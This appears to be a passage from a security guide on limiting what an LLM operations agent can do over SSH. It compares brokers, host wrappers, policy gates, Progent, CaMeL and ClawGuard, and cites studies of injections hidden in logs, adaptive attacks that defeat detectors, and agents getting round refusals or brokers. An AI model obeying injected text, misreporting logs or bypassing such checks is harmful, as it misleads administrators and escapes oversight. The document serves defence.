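Most of that loss came from four tasks whose prompts deliberately asked for shell features that ShellPlan doesn't support. These tasks account for 15 of the 19 completions lost across the ten models. On six ordinary development tasks, completions fell only from 53 to 49 of 60. The loss also varied by model. Six frontier models completed all 60 benign tasks without a gate and 56 with ShellPlan. Four smaller models fell from 33 to 18 of 40 because they were worse at finding another way to do the job after a refusal.

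No one was available to approve commands in this experiment, so every command that ShellPlan would have referred to a person failed. An administrator on duty might have enabled the agents to complete more tasks, but with more interruptions.

Recorded sessions give a more realistic measure of those interruptions. On one set of real coding tasks, ShellPlan admitted 343 of 456 read-only steps. On another it admitted none of 108, because the agent started every command by changing directory, which ShellPlan doesn't support. Changing directory and one utility that numbers lines caused 198 of the 221 refusals in the two sets. Supporting both seems feasible, so refusals may become less common, but the tested version would have been unusable with the second agent.

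### A language model as the judge

The judge in Li's experiment was DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, running on a remote service. It let through 6 of 90 attacks, far fewer than Roo Code's checker, and agents using it completed 13 more benign tasks than agents using ShellPlan. It can handle syntax and programs that nobody has written a rule for, which makes it attractive for open-ended work.

Its delay of about six seconds per task may be acceptable for an agent that restarts a service a few times a day. Its error rate is a bigger problem when attackers can keep trying, because with a 6.7% chance of success per attempt, at least one of ten independent attempts would succeed about half the time. An attacker who learns from refusals may succeed more often.

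No attack succeeded against ShellPlan in 90 runs, but the true success rate may still be above zero. Li gives a 95% confidence interval of 0 to 4.1%, compared with 3.1% to 13.8% for the judge. In another test with 250 attack runs, no attack succeeded against ShellPlan, whereas 146 succeeded without a gate. But Li designed both the attacks and the defence, so results from an independent group would be more convincing.

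A judge also does not solve the original problem, because the shell can still interpret the string differently if it receives the same string afterwards. A judge would be more useful as an additional check on a typed operation or an argument vector, where it could assess whether the action suits the task without having to interpret the text.

### Judging a typed action

A system can avoid shell text instead of compiling it. Jing (2026), in *What a Policy Gate Can and Cannot Know*, tests a gate that judges a structured description of an action, including what the action does, which files it affects and which program carries it out. An agent can send its request in this form, much as the `shop` agent calls a typed operation. If it sends a command string instead, a separate component translates the string first. That component doesn't guess at constructs it can't work out in advance, and the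 gate doesn't allow them.

Jing tested 65 commands and scripts with and without the gate. Without it, 25 had effects outside the permitted area. The gate prevented all of these effects and blocked none of the harmless commands or scripts. The test was small, and Jing is an independent researcher testing his own system, but he also looked for weaknesses in the test cases. He deliberately made 50 changes to the gate's code, and the tests detected 46 of them. Three of the other four revealed situations that no test case covered.

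Jing's gate can't follow changes from one statement to the next or detect effects outside the file system. Restarting `shop` is one such effect, since `systemctl` only sends a message to systemd. The gate could check which program runs, but it couldn't assess the restart by its effect on files. The broker's `restart_service` operation avoids this problem because the administrator has already decided what it does.

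### Why a broker over SSH has the same problem

ParseGap tested approval gates on the machine where the commands ran. It didn't test a broker or an SSH connection, so applying its findings to brokers requires an inference from how SSH works, though a fairly direct one.

Suppose a broker offers a free-form tool, `run_command`. The broker checks each command string and sends it to a host over SSH. The SSH server then passes the string to the account's login shell, as OpenBSD documents. The shell may interpret the string differently from the broker, so the host may run something other than what the broker approved. The eight coding agents have the same arrangement, except that here a network separates the check from the shell.

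A broker can have this problem even if it starts with a clean argument vector. OpenBSD's *ssh*, the manual for the standard client, explains that the client joins the command and its arguments with spaces before it sends them. Ylonen and Lonvick leave no alternative in the protocol's request to run a command, which has room for only one string. The log search from the start of this section would change on the way:

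```
broker checks:  ["grep", "connection reset", "shop.log"]
client sends:   grep connection reset shop.log
host runs:      ["grep", "connection", "reset", "shop.log"]
```

The host now searches for the word "connection" in two files, one of them called `reset`. The search only fails, but the host has run a command with four items when the broker approved one with three. If an argument contains characters with a special meaning in the shell, the consequences can be worse.

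Unlike a local gate, a remote broker normally has no access to the host's variables or directories, so it can't predict how the shell will expand the command string. Login shells may also differ among the 40 hosts. Running ShellPlan on the broker wouldn't solve this, because the broker would have to turn the approved plan back into a string for SSH.

The other two gaps can also appear at a broker. A permitted program's arguments have the same effects whether the command comes from a local shell or over the network. A broker that uses a root key for commands on its allowlist and a limited key for everything else would weaken the confinement whenever it approved a command.

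Li's percentages shouldn't be used to estimate how often brokers fail, even if the failures have the same cause. Li's attacker controls files in the directory where the agent works, while the attacker in the `shop` example has no such control over the hosts, so some of the 55 argument attacks might fail there. A broker's policy may also be much narrower than those in the study.

SSH has had a related problem. The file-copying program `scp` used to have the remote shell expand patterns in file names, and a name without careful extra quoting could run as a command there. OpenSSH 9.0 (2022) made `scp` use the SFTP protocol by default, which doesn't need the quoting that OpenSSH's developers called "finicky and brittle".

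A broker can similarly quote every argument so that the remote shell restores the original vector, but this depends on correct quoting for the login shell on every host. Alternatively, a program on the host can receive the string through a forced command and interpret it without a shell. ShellPlan might be able to do this for an agent with a more open-ended job. Li tested something similar on a single machine by turning off Codex CLI's own shell and offering ShellPlan as an MCP tool. Five attacks that had worked against the ordinary Codex CLI then failed.

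That test also showed that a program can start without passing through any command gate. Before the model had produced anything, Codex CLI ran git to check the state of the project, and the project's configuration made git start another program outside the sandbox. ShellPlan could not check this program because no tool call was involved.

The `shop` broker doesn't need ShellPlan, because the wrapper on each host already carries out the three operations without a shell interpreting the agent's text.

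## What host and broker each stop after a prompt injection

The wrapper and the broker can't tell whether an attacker wrote a request, so it makes sense to judge them by what they do after an injection has worked. Assuming a successful injection is realistic for an agent that reads logs. In *LogJack* (2026), a test of injections through cloud logs, the model Llama 3.3 70B ran the injected commands word for word in 86.2% of the trials that let it act. Suppose the `shop` agent has read a hostile log line and now sends whatever call the attacker wants.

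### Five calls from a steered agent

The table compares three arrangements. With the host alone, the agent's machine holds an SSH key for `shopagent`, and every host has the wrapper and the sudo rule. With the broker alone, the broker offers its three tools and limits restarts to two in ten minutes, but its own key lets it run any command as root on the hosts. With both, the broker's key only lets it start the wrapper.

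| The attacker's call | Host alone | Broker alone | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stop `shop` on web17, which isn't on the list | Refuses | Refuses | Refuse |
| Show 5,000 log lines | Refuses | Refuses | Refuse |
| Restart `shop` on all 40 hosts at once | Permits all 40 | Permits two, then asks a person | Permit two, then ask a person |
| Use a forgotten SSH key to avoid the broker | Permits the three operations if the key opens `shopagent`, or more if it opens another account | Has no chance to refuse | Same as host alone |
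| Show 200 log lines that contain customer data or another injection | Permits | Permits, but can remove known secrets | Permit, but can remove known secrets |

**An operation outside the list** fails because both components have the complete list. The wrapper rejects `stop` because it matches none of the three permitted forms, and the broker has no tool for it. Having both checks helps if one breaks, for example because an intruder takes over the broker or a later change to its code lets an extra operation through. It doesn't help if the administrator used the same faulty list for both.

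**A forbidden argument** also fails, because both the host and the broker can read the request and reject a value of 5,000 when the limit is 500. Some limits depend on the caller. The broker can refuse a restart request from a support worker's agent, but the host can't if every request arrives under the same key.

**The 40 restarts** look harmless from any single host. Each wrapper receives the word `restart` once, as it would after a real fault, and has no information about the other 39 requests. The broker counts the requests and refuses any after the second. A host can also check whether `shop` is answering, which this broker doesn't do. If the hosts use the `restart-shop` script described earlier, which refuses to restart a healthy service, the attacker can't restart `shop` even on two hosts unless it has stopped responding there.

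**A call that bypasses the broker** is subject only to the host's restrictions, so what the attacker can do depends on which account the key opens. If the key opens `shopagent` and the administrator set `ForceCommand` for the whole account, the attacker can still run only the three operations, but can send 40 restarts at once. If the key opens root's account, the wrapper doesn't run.

**The log read** is a legitimate request, but the agent may then copy customer data from the log into a web request or a public ticket. The host and the broker have already allowed the read by then, so only a control on the agent's machine or network can stop the data from leaving. If the log contains another injection, the agent's next call goes through the same checks, with the same results.

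Some injections change only what the model reports, so there is no further call for the host or broker to check. *Poisoning the Watchtower* (2026) covers injections against models that help security staff read logs. In one example, an attacker sent a web server a request that attempted to insert database commands. It also contained text that imitated the end of the log, followed by a verdict that the traffic was harmless. The model, gpt-4o-mini, reported routine traffic. An agent that looks after `shop` could mislead its administrator in the same way without making a forbidden request.

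A broker can reduce this risk by controlling what it returns. *Securing and Auditing Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) describes an experiment in which attackers planted misleading monitoring data that steered operations agents into compromising their own systems. A filter that used the structure of the data blocked those attacks without reducing normal performance. The `shop` broker could split each access-log line into fields and return only the time, status code and response time, leaving out the requested address and browser name because a visitor can write them. This would be enough to diagnose some faults, but not those that depend on which page a visitor requested.

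### A harmful call that the rules permit

The restarts and the log read succeed for the same reason as the write to Tymshare's billing file. The agent has permission, and nothing in the request shows whose purpose it serves. The host's key and the broker's token both identify the agent, so the visitor who wrote the log line needs neither. Using both checks therefore doesn't solve the confused deputy problem.

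Better permissions don't completely solve this either. *Taming Various Privilege Escalation in LLM-Based Agent Systems* (Ji, Wu and colleagues, 2026) defines privilege escalation as any action outside the smallest set needed for the user's task. Suppose the administrator tells the agent to keep `shop` running on web17 and restart it if it hangs, and an attacker then writes log lines that look like a hang. A restart belongs to the smallest set for that task, so by this definition the agent hasn't escalated its privileges, and a system that enforced least privilege perfectly would still permit the restart. Ji and colleagues also acknowledge that the smallest set is often unknown in advance.

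Distinguishing a real hang from a forged one requires evidence other than the log. The `restart-shop` script gets it by requesting a page from the service. An administrator who approves restarts can also check for such evidence, but the agent's summary is not enough, because the attacker may have influenced it.

### Narrowing permissions to the task

Many injected calls fall outside the task, and a broker can stop those by narrowing the agent's permissions before the agent reads any untrusted text. If the administrator asks why web17 is slow, the agent needs that host's status and log. The broker could limit the agent to 501 of the 20,080 requests on the list, and none of those 501 restarts anything. An injected instruction to restart all 40 hosts would then fail at the first host.

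Somebody has to turn each task into rules. Three research systems, Progent, CaMeL and ClawGuard, have a language model do most of this work.

**Progent** places a policy check between an agent and its tools. Shi, He and colleagues (2025), in *Progent*, have a model read the user's task and the list of tools and write rules about tool names and arguments. For the slow host, the rules might be:

```
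allow show_status  when host == "web17"
allow show_log     when host == "web17" and lines <= 500
```

Progent refuses any call that no rule allows. The check itself is ordinary code, so an injection can't talk it into a different answer.

A task can need more than its first description suggested, so the model may also propose changes to the rules as the agent works. This is risky because the model reads tool results when it writes a change. Progent therefore passes each proposal to an SMT solver, a program that can determine whether any values satisfy a set of logical conditions. The solver checks whether the proposed policy allows only calls that the current policy already allows.

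If the model proposes lowering the log limit to 200 lines, the new policy allows no call that the old one blocked, so Progent applies it automatically. If the model proposes allowing `restart_service` on web17, the solver finds a newly permitted call, and Progent requires approval. Text in a log can still lead the model to propose this change, but Progent won't apply it unless an approver consents.

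Shi and colleagues tested Progent on AgentDojo, a benchmark that simulates tasks in banking, travel, messaging and office work and places injections in some tool results. Without Progent, 39.9% of the attacks succeeded. A policy written once from the user's task cut this to 2.5%. When the policy could be updated and every expansion was approved automatically, 1.0% of the attacks succeeded. None succeeded when a simulated reviewer rejected unsuitable rules. Only 6% of the updates needed approval. On another benchmark, ASB, Progent cut the success rate from 70.3% to 3.9%.

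These results exclude the hardest cases for the `shop` agent. Shi and colleagues state that Progent can't stop an attack that stays within the permissions the task needs. They removed two AgentDojo attacks of this kind, in which injected text steers the agent towards a different but legitimate hotel. They used GPT-4o in most tests, so newer models might give different results.

**CaMeL** fixes the agent's plan as well as its permissions. According to *AutoDojo* (2026), a benchmark of defences against prompt injection, a privileged model writes a program from the user's request alone, and a quarantined model reads the untrusted data but can't call tools. CaMeL runs the program and checks each tool call against policies about where its arguments came from.

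For `shop`, the program might read the log of web17, ask the quarantined model whether the service has hung, and restart web17 if the answer is yes. A hostile log line couldn't add a restart of web18, because the program contains no such step, but it could still cause a false yes that restarts web17. CaMeL comes closer than the other two to solving the confused deputy problem because it records the source of each value, but it can't check whether a value from the right source is true.

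*Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (2026) cites AgentDojo tests under attack in which CaMeL completed 77% of tasks, compared with 84% for an undefended agent, and no injection within CaMeL's threat model succeeded. CaMeL's programs are written in a restricted form of Python, and *Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025) argues that features of the language, such as exception handling, make strong guarantees about data flow difficult. A fixed program suits a routine restart better than an investigation whose next step depends on what the agent finds.

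In *ClawGuard* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2026), the agent's own model writes lists of permitted and forbidden network destinations, file paths and commands before it calls any tool. ClawGuard asks the user to confirm these lists. The user can edit them, but can't override a set of basic prohibitions, such as the ban on access to stored credentials. ClawGuard then permits or refuses each call according to the lists, and asks the user about calls that the lists don't cover.

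Zhao and colleagues tested it with five models. For attacks hidden in web pages and local files, the models already prevented at least 92.78% without help, and ClawGuard raised this to between 99.08% and 100%. Attacks in tool descriptions or in skills, which are files of instructions that extend an agent, were more successful. The average share of attacks prevented rose as follows:

| Benchmark | Where the attack is | Without ClawGuard | With ClawGuard |
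|---|---|---|---|
| SkillInject | Skill files | 56.67% | 86.67% |
| MCPTox | MCP tools | 62.10% | 89.50% |
| MCPSecurityBench | MCP tools | 75.86% | 94.21% |

In a separate test of ordinary work, agents kept 87.4% of their original performance when ClawGuard refused every call that needed approval, and 95.1% when a user could approve up to three calls per task. Web tasks lost the most because they involve more unexpected destinations.

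ClawGuard checks shell commands against text patterns, so the mismatch between filters and shells described in the previous section could affect it too. *INFUSE* (2026), another benchmark, shows the same difficulty with Progent. To test Progent's approach on an agent that writes free-form shell commands, *INFUSE* first had to split each command into the programs it starts and the places where its data goes. The three `shop` tools make this step unnecessary.

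### When a model writes the policy

How well a policy works depends on how well the model writing it understands the task. In the AgentDojo tests, Progent kept the attack success rate below 5% with every policy-writing model. Most of its failures on ASB involved malicious tools whose names and descriptions closely resembled those of useful ones. Shi and colleagues doubt that a person could have told them apart without knowing which tools to trust.

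With weaker models, ClawGuard disrupted ordinary tasks more and prevented fewer attacks. When it refused every call that needed approval, performance on ordinary tasks fell by 8.1% with GPT-5.4 and 21.6% with DeepSeek-V3.2. Zhao and colleagues suggest that stronger models write more precise rules. On suspicious skills from a public collection, ClawGuard with the weakest model prevented only 66% to 68% of attacks in several categories, partly because the same model wrote the rules and judged whether each skill was safe.

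*Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026) warns that hostile tool results may cause Progent to relax its rules when it updates them. The solver prevents this from happening silently, but that doesn't help if the approver accepts every request. When Shi and colleagues tried three attacks aimed at the updates and approved every request automatically, the attack success rate rose only slightly. *AutoDojo* points out that such tests can underestimate the risk if the attacker optimises against a different policy-writing model from the one in use.

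For `shop`, the model's rules should only narrow the administrator's list. Progent's fixed rules don't guarantee this by themselves. The model can't permit a call that a fixed rule forbids, but its policy decides any call that no fixed rule mentions. The administrator can avoid this problem by running the task check inside the broker, which offers only three tools and still enforces its own limits. The broker must also get the task directly from the administrator, since an agent steered by an injection could describe a broader task.

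This works well for a specific request about web17, but it does little for an agent with a standing instruction to watch all 40 hosts and restart whatever fails, because that task may need any of the 20,080 requests. Such an agent still depends on the restart limit and on checks of the service itself.

### Why detecting injections isn't a sufficient boundary

Many products and research systems try to recognise hostile text and keep it away from the agent, which would be simpler than restricting the agent's commands. Their published results often look excellent. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) tested 12 defences against prompt injections and jailbreaks, which are attempts by users to get forbidden answers from a model. The attack success rates originally published for most of these defences were near zero.

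Those earlier tests mainly used fixed collections of attacks or general methods that nobody had adapted to the defence. Nasr and colleagues used adaptive attacks, which try a text, measure how well it works and improve it repeatedly. Some of their methods were automatic, and they also ran a competition with more than 500 people. The table shows some of the automatic results for prompt injection:

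| Defence | How it works | Successful adaptive attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Spotlighting | Marks untrusted text and tells the model to ignore instructions in it | Above 95% |
| Prompt Sandwiching | Repeats the user's request after the untrusted text | Above 95% |
| MetaSecAlign | Trains the model on examples of attacks | 96% |
| Protect AI, PromptGuard, Model Armor | Use a separate detector | Above 90% |
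| PIGuard | Uses a separate detector | 71% |
| MELON | Runs the model again without the user's task and compares the tool calls | 76%, or 95% if the attacker knows the design |

Fixed attacks had succeeded as little as 1% of the time against the two prompting methods and 2% against MetaSecAlign. The tests differed, so these figures can't be used to rank the defences. On a selected set of cases, the automatic search succeeded 69% of the time, and the human participants together succeeded every time.

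Many successful injected texts presented the harmful action as a company rule or as a step that the user's task required, so they didn't look like attacks. A detector strict enough to catch them would also reject many harmless messages. Logs pose the same problem, because an entry about a service needing a restart may be genuine.

The attackers had plenty of computing power, which a visitor to `shop` might lack. Their automatic attacks on detectors also received the detector's confidence score after each attempt. A visitor wouldn't normally see that score, but could practise on a copy of a public detector. Nasr and colleagues still consider detectors useful against unsophisticated attacks, as one part of a wider defence.

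Later work supports this caution, although in Zhao and colleagues' tests, GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 prevented every attack hidden in web pages and local files without any added defence. But those attacks were fixed, and without ClawGuard, GPT-5.4 prevented only 64.38% of the attacks in MCPTox. *LogJack* tested an open-source detector and detectors from Amazon, Google and Microsoft's cloud services, and found that log formatting defeated all of them when they checked the incoming text.

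Systems that restrict actions also need to be tested against attackers who adapt to the defence. *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses* argues that confidence in Progent, CaMeL and similar systems is premature, because their reported figures come from attacks that existed before the defences did. An adaptive attacker's gain depends on where a model takes part in the decision. The attacker can try to influence a policy update or mislead an approver, but the `shop` wrapper rejects any string outside its list of 502, whatever the text in a log says.

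### Jing's comparison of a policy gate with AppArmor

Jing measured what a gate and a kernel mechanism each prevent when the harmful action has already been chosen. The gate, introduced in the previous section, checks a structured action and returns allow, ask or deny. It follows any links before checking a file.

Jing ran 65 payloads (commands and scripts) on a Linux system with decoy files and compared the files before and after each run. Fifty-seven of the payloads should have been refused, and eight were harmless. An escape is a payload that should have been refused but changed the files.

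| Setting | Escapes among 57 forbidden payloads | Harmless payloads blocked, of 8 |
|---|---|---|
| No gate | 25 | 0 |
| Gate blocks "deny" | 0 | 0 |
| Gate blocks "deny" and "ask" | 0 | 8 |
| Same, after removing template text | 0 | 0 |
| AppArmor profile with the gate's policy | 8 | 0 |

The other 32 forbidden payloads had no observed forbidden effect even without the gate, so the 25 escapes are the fairer measure of its benefit.

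Jing gives two reasons why AppArmor left eight escapes. First, a profile that lets a program write in a working area can't also stop the program from destroying that area, whereas the gate has a separate rule to protect it. Second, AppArmor's rules go by path, and Linux can make the same file available under several paths. The gate also compares the identity of the file itself, so a protected file stays protected under a second path.

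This is consistent with Li's finding that a read-only sandbox stopped all 55 argument attacks on Codex CLI, because that sandbox had no writable project area for an attack to destroy. A kernel mechanism works best when the policy can forbid a whole kind of access, and an agent that has to make changes needs finer rules as well. Jing's comparison also favours the gate somewhat, because he designed the policy around distinctions that the gate can make. AppArmor continues to apply while a program runs, including to effects that the gate's check missed.

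The stricter setting blocked all eight harmless payloads because Jing's generator had put comments and template lines around the real commands, and the gate returned "ask" for that added text. None of the 532 "ask" results was for a real action. With the added text removed, the stricter setting blocked the same 57 forbidden payloads and no harmless ones. An administrator testing a strict gate could easily mistake such a fault for an unavoidable effect of strict security.

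Each approval in Jing's system produces a single-use credential tied to the operation, the exact files, the full argument vector and a digest of the content. The credential fails if an agent repeats the request or changes an argument. Approvals at the `shop` broker need the same protection, though it wouldn't help if the administrator approved a request that an attacker had caused.

Checking these credentials gets slower as they accumulate, because the program reads its whole record of them each time. With 10,000 credentials, one check took about 19 milliseconds, or 38 if the system also read a second record. With 100,000, the times were about 218 and 440 milliseconds. Jing proposes keeping the processed record in memory but hasn't implemented this. The delay would hardly matter for a broker that handles a few restarts a day.

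**The log of the experiment** was in a directory that the payloads could change. With the gate off, one payload emptied the log, deleting the 47 rows already written in that run, and another added a false entry. The file comparison didn't cover this directory, so it recorded no effect from the first payload. Jing now copies the log before each run and restores it afterwards, but notes that this isn't a security boundary while payloads can still write to the directory. The `shop` administrator should keep the broker's log where neither the agent nor the hosts can alter it.

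### How far Jing's results reach

The gate also gave the expected answer in all 61 cases of a fixed test table, in two rounds. Jing then translated 216 commands from an earlier Windows study, and the gate allowed 30 that it should have stopped by that study's standard. He attributes 20 of these to the translation or to commands that no longer contained the attack after translation. The gate allowed the other ten because it protects areas of the Linux file system, while the Windows rules protected certain names.

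Two faults appeared only during this work, both in the translator, which turns text into a structured action. When it failed to parse a command, it could pass on an empty list of arguments, which left the gate with nothing to refuse. Jing changed it to report an error instead. He also relaxed a rule that sent actions without a file path to a person, and the gate then permitted a recursive deletion because the translator had missed the path. The old rule had masked this mistake. The `shop` agent avoids the translation step by sending typed operations from the start.

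Moving rules between operating systems can also change what they protect. Windows ignores case in environment variable names, but Linux doesn't. A rule that uses such a variable to identify a protected directory may therefore point to a different place, or to nothing, even if the translation looks exact.

Jing also sent the test cases to three models through an outside service, which labelled them Claude Opus 5, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash and GPT-6 Astra. Each model's most common choice was to run the action immediately on 24.2%, 4.0% and 52.5%, respectively, of the 99 requests that the gate refuses. On most of the others, it was to ask for a person's approval. These results are weak evidence about those particular models because Jing couldn't verify the labels, and 114 of 7,065 answers referred to text that he hadn't sent.

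The main result is also limited because Jing wrote the gate, its rules and many of the tests, so they may share blind spots. The payloads ran one after another on the same system, where blocking one could change the effect of the next. In three of 117 runs, the file comparison couldn't identify the cause of some changes, because it can't fully track files that a payload creates while it runs. An independent set of payloads would better test whether the gate prevents every escape.

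## Combining a broker with restrictions on the host

A request sent through the broker succeeds only if both the broker and the host permit it. If the agent has a route around the broker, such as a forgotten SSH key for the same account, it can make any request the host permits, including those the broker would refuse.

Suppose the administrator has asked why web17 is slow, and the broker has narrowed the agent's permissions to the 501 requests for that host's status and log. An attacker who steers the agent could then do the following:

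| Broker permits | Hosts permit | Through the broker | By a route around the broker |
|---|---|---|---|
| 501 requests | Any command as root | 501 requests | Any command as root |
| Any command | 20,080 requests | 20,080 requests | 20,080 requests |
| 501 requests | 20,080 requests | 501 requests | 20,080 requests |

### Limit the hosts first

The administrator should limit the hosts first, because that reduces what the attacker can do in both of the last two columns. Closing the other routes comes next, because it makes the last column irrelevant. Narrowing the broker's rules comes last, because those rules have no effect on requests that avoid the broker.

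An administrator who knows about a stray key should delete it immediately. But nobody can be sure of having found every key, whereas an administrator can finish installing the wrapper on 40 hosts. The limits also have to cover every account that a stray key might open, including root's.

Some routes around the broker are part of the agent itself. *aiAuthZ* (2026), which describes an authorization gateway on a separate machine, points out that an agent's software may have built-in tools. An attacker who takes over that software can use those tools without going through the gateway. The gateway can't prevent this alone, so the administrator has to remove the tools or restrict what they can reach.

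An administrator can't always start by restricting the host. PrivX, a commercial access broker, can also restrict SSH commands. Its *SSH command restrictions* describes host permissions as the way to give users the same rights however they connect, and offers the broker's command lists for servers that an administrator can't reconfigure or that need only temporary access. For such a server, blocking connections that bypass the broker matters even more. A firewall that accepts SSH connections only from the broker would be a good start.

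An agent can get around a refusal by passing the work to another agent. *Bounded Agents* (2026) proposes a gateway that narrows the permissions at each handover, so the second agent can do only what both agents may do. The systems behind the gateway still run their own checks.

This assumes that a request must pass every check. *AgentKernel* (2026), a design for an agent operating system, warns that if policies combined as a union, one permissive policy could override all the others. Rules within a single layer often combine that way. For example, a broad sudo entry still applies when a narrow one is beside it. An administrator who adds a strict rule to a layer should therefore check that no looser rule there permits the same request.

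The broker and the host must also interpret a request the same way. If the host's shell interprets a string differently from the broker that approved it, the named request is in both sets, but running it may do something that neither set allows.

### How often both checks fail

Suppose the broker misses 5% of the hostile calls it should refuse, and the host misses 10%. These figures are only an illustration. Of 1,000 such calls, the broker lets 50 through. If the host's errors are independent of the broker's, the host misses 10% of those 50, so five calls get past both checks, or 0.5%. If the host misses every call that the broker misses, all 50 get through, and the second check hasn't helped at all. In general:

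```
P(both miss) = P(broker misses) × P(host misses, given that the broker missed)
```

With these figures, the share of calls that get through can be anywhere from zero to 5%. It is 2.5% if the host catches half of the calls that the broker misses.

Both checks also refuse some legitimate calls. If the broker wrongly refuses 3% and the host 4%, and their errors are independent, together they refuse 1 − 0.97 × 0.96, or about 6.9%. Independence makes little difference here, because the total must lie between 4% and 7%. Adding a second check will therefore almost certainly block more legitimate calls, but its benefit depends on whether the two checks miss different harmful calls.

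If each attempt had an independent 0.5% chance of passing both checks, an attacker making 100 attempts would have about a 39% chance of succeeding at least once. At 5% per attempt, the chance would be over 99%. But exact rules give the same result every time, so once an attacker finds a call that both checks wrongly permit, it will keep working until someone changes a rule.

These rates exclude hostile calls of a kind the rules intentionally allow, such as a badly timed restart. Repeating the same list on the host can't catch them.

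### What makes errors shared

If the broker and the host use the same library to parse commands, a fault in that library can cause both to miss the same forbidden command.

If a script generates both the broker's schema and the wrapper's checks from one file, an error in that file affects both. For example, if someone types 5,000 instead of 500 as the log limit, both will permit the longer log. A language model that writes both sets of rules from one description can cause the same problem.

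If one administrator account can both edit the broker's policy and install files on all 40 hosts, an intruder who takes it over can remove both restrictions. The broker's machine also shouldn't have the credentials for changing the hosts' rules.

The two checks are less likely to make the same errors when they examine different things. *On the Effectiveness of Kernel-Level Evidence for Agent Security* (2026) gives the example of a tool call with arguments that look correct, but which runs a program that reads stored cloud credentials and sends them to an attacker. A broker that checks only the arguments would allow the call, but a kernel rule against reading the credentials file or a firewall rule against the connection could still stop the theft.

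For `shop`, the page request in the `restart-shop` script is this kind of check, because the broker examines only who asked for the restart and how many restarts came before it.

Giving the broker and the host different rules also has a drawback, because the two sets can gradually become inconsistent. Generating both from one list prevents this, but an error in the list then affects both layers. A reasonable compromise is to generate the broker's detailed rules from the list and have a second person write the host's few outer limits by hand.

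### A typed operation and a matching wrapper

The simplest combination uses the broker's three tools and the host's wrapper. A small table connects them:

| Tool call at the broker | String that the host receives |
|---|---|
| `show_status`, host web17 | `status` |
| `show_log`, host web17, 200 lines | `log 200` |
| `restart_service`, host web17 | `restart` |

For a restart, the broker makes its usual checks, then sends `restart` using a key that can only start the wrapper. The wrapper and sudo each check the request again against their own rules.

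The string `restart` contains nothing for a shell to interpret, so the broker and the host can't parse it differently. If a fault makes the broker send the wrong string, the host either rejects it or carries out another permitted operation.

aibunny, in *agent-ssh*, describes a small open-source broker that provides the first half of this arrangement. An administrator defines named command profiles, such as one that shows a service's log, and lists the profiles permitted on each server. The broker refuses to load a profile with special shell characters in its template, and it puts single quotes around every value that a caller supplies.

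The setup instructions don't include a matching wrapper, so a shell on the host still interprets the command, and the quoting has to be correct for that shell. An administrator can also enable sessions in which the agent can run any command. These sessions require an approval reference, such as a ticket number, but the current version doesn't verify it cryptographically. If the host had the `shop` wrapper, even an unrestricted session would be limited to the 502 permitted strings.

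### A certificate for one command

A broker can also put the approved command into an SSH certificate that soon expires. The host then runs that command because a signing key it trusts has signed it. For a restart of web17, the process would be:

1. The broker checks the request as before.
2. It creates a new key pair in memory and sends the public key to a signing service, together with the approved operation and the host name.
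3. The signing service checks the request again and signs a certificate that names one command and expires after a minute.
4. The broker connects to web17 with the certificate, and the SSH server runs the command in it, whatever string the broker sends.
5. The broker discards the private key.

The signing service could create the certificate with this command:

```
ssh-keygen -s ca_key -I shop-agent-request-4711 -n shop-web17 -V +1m \
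    -O clear -O source-address=192.0.2.10 \
    -O force-command="/usr/bin/sudo /usr/local/sbin/restart-shop" \
    request_key.pub
```

*SSH Certificate Format* (Miller, 2026), a draft standard based on OpenSSH's existing format, separates restrictions from permissions. Restrictions such as the forced command and the permitted addresses are "critical options", and a server must refuse a certificate containing one it doesn't recognise. Permissions such as port forwarding are "extensions", and a server ignores any it doesn't recognise. An old server may therefore refuse a valid certificate, but it shouldn't ignore a restriction or grant a permission that it doesn't recognise.

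The certificate format has no field for the target host. A user certificate contains names called principals, which are often account names. As Miller explains, each server has its own rules for matching principals to accounts. If the principal were `shopagent`, the certificate could be used for a minute to restart `shop` on any of the 40 hosts. The example uses `shop-web17` instead, and web17 would have a file that permits only that principal to log in as `shopagent`.

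The certificate is also reusable until it expires, unlike the single-use credentials in Jing's system. Someone who stole both the certificate and its private key could repeat the restart during that minute, but only from the broker's address. Miller's draft defines no way to revoke a certificate early, which is another reason to keep its lifetime short. With a short lifetime, the hosts' clocks must agree closely with the signing service's clock.

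This design moves trust from the broker to the signing service. If an attacker tricks that service into signing the wrong command, or steals its key, every host that trusts the key will accept the attacker's command. A signing service that signs whatever the broker requests adds little protection against an intruder on the broker. The service should check each operation against its own short list of permitted operations, and preferably verify the user's token too.

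A `ForceCommand` for the whole account would conflict with this design, since only one forced command can run. Without it, `shopagent` can run any command that a signed certificate contains and its rights allow. The administrator can restore a limit on the host by replacing the account's login shell with a small program. The SSH server passes a forced command to the login shell, so this program can check it against the list of permitted commands and start the matching one without another shell.

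Many brokers use short-lived certificates that don't name a command. iddio's *The SSH Adapter* (2026) describes certificates that last about five minutes and work only from the proxy's address. These certificates limit who can log in and for how long, but only the proxy restricts the command. The proxy has to split compound commands to classify them, so it may interpret a command differently from the host's shell.

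For `shop`, the wrapper is simpler and gives almost the same protection. Single-command certificates make more sense when the list of approved commands changes often, because the administrator doesn't have to update a wrapper on every host.

### A central decision for every command

Network engineers have long used a third arrangement, in which a router or other network device requests permission from a central server before running a command. The usual protocol is TACACS+, which Dahm, Ota and colleagues (2020) describe in *The Terminal Access Controller Access-Control System Plus (TACACS+) Protocol*.

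Suppose an engineer logs in to a router and types `show version`. With authorization for each command turned on, the router does the following:

1. It splits the line into a command name and arguments.
2. It sends the server a request with the user's name, the user's address and these fields:

```
service=shell
cmd=show
cmd-arg=version
```

3. The server compares the request with its rules and replies with a pass, a fail or an error.
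4. After a pass, the router runs the command. The server can also send different arguments for the router to use instead.
5. After a fail, the router refuses the command.

An error means that the server didn't reach a decision, so the router must act as if it couldn't contact the server. It may then try a backup server or use rules stored on the router. A fail, by contrast, is a decision that the router has to follow.

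An attacker who can interrupt the connection can make the router use the local rules. If these permit more than the central rules, the attacker gains permissions by causing an outage. On the `shop` hosts, the local rules could permit the status and log operations but refuse restarts. A person would then have to log in to restart the service during an outage.

In this arrangement, the check runs on the device, so it also covers commands that didn't come through the broker. For `shop`, the wrapper on each host could request approval from the central server before every restart. The server could then enforce the limit of two restarts in ten minutes even on someone using a stray key for `shopagent`, which neither the broker nor a single host can do. But every restart would depend on another service.

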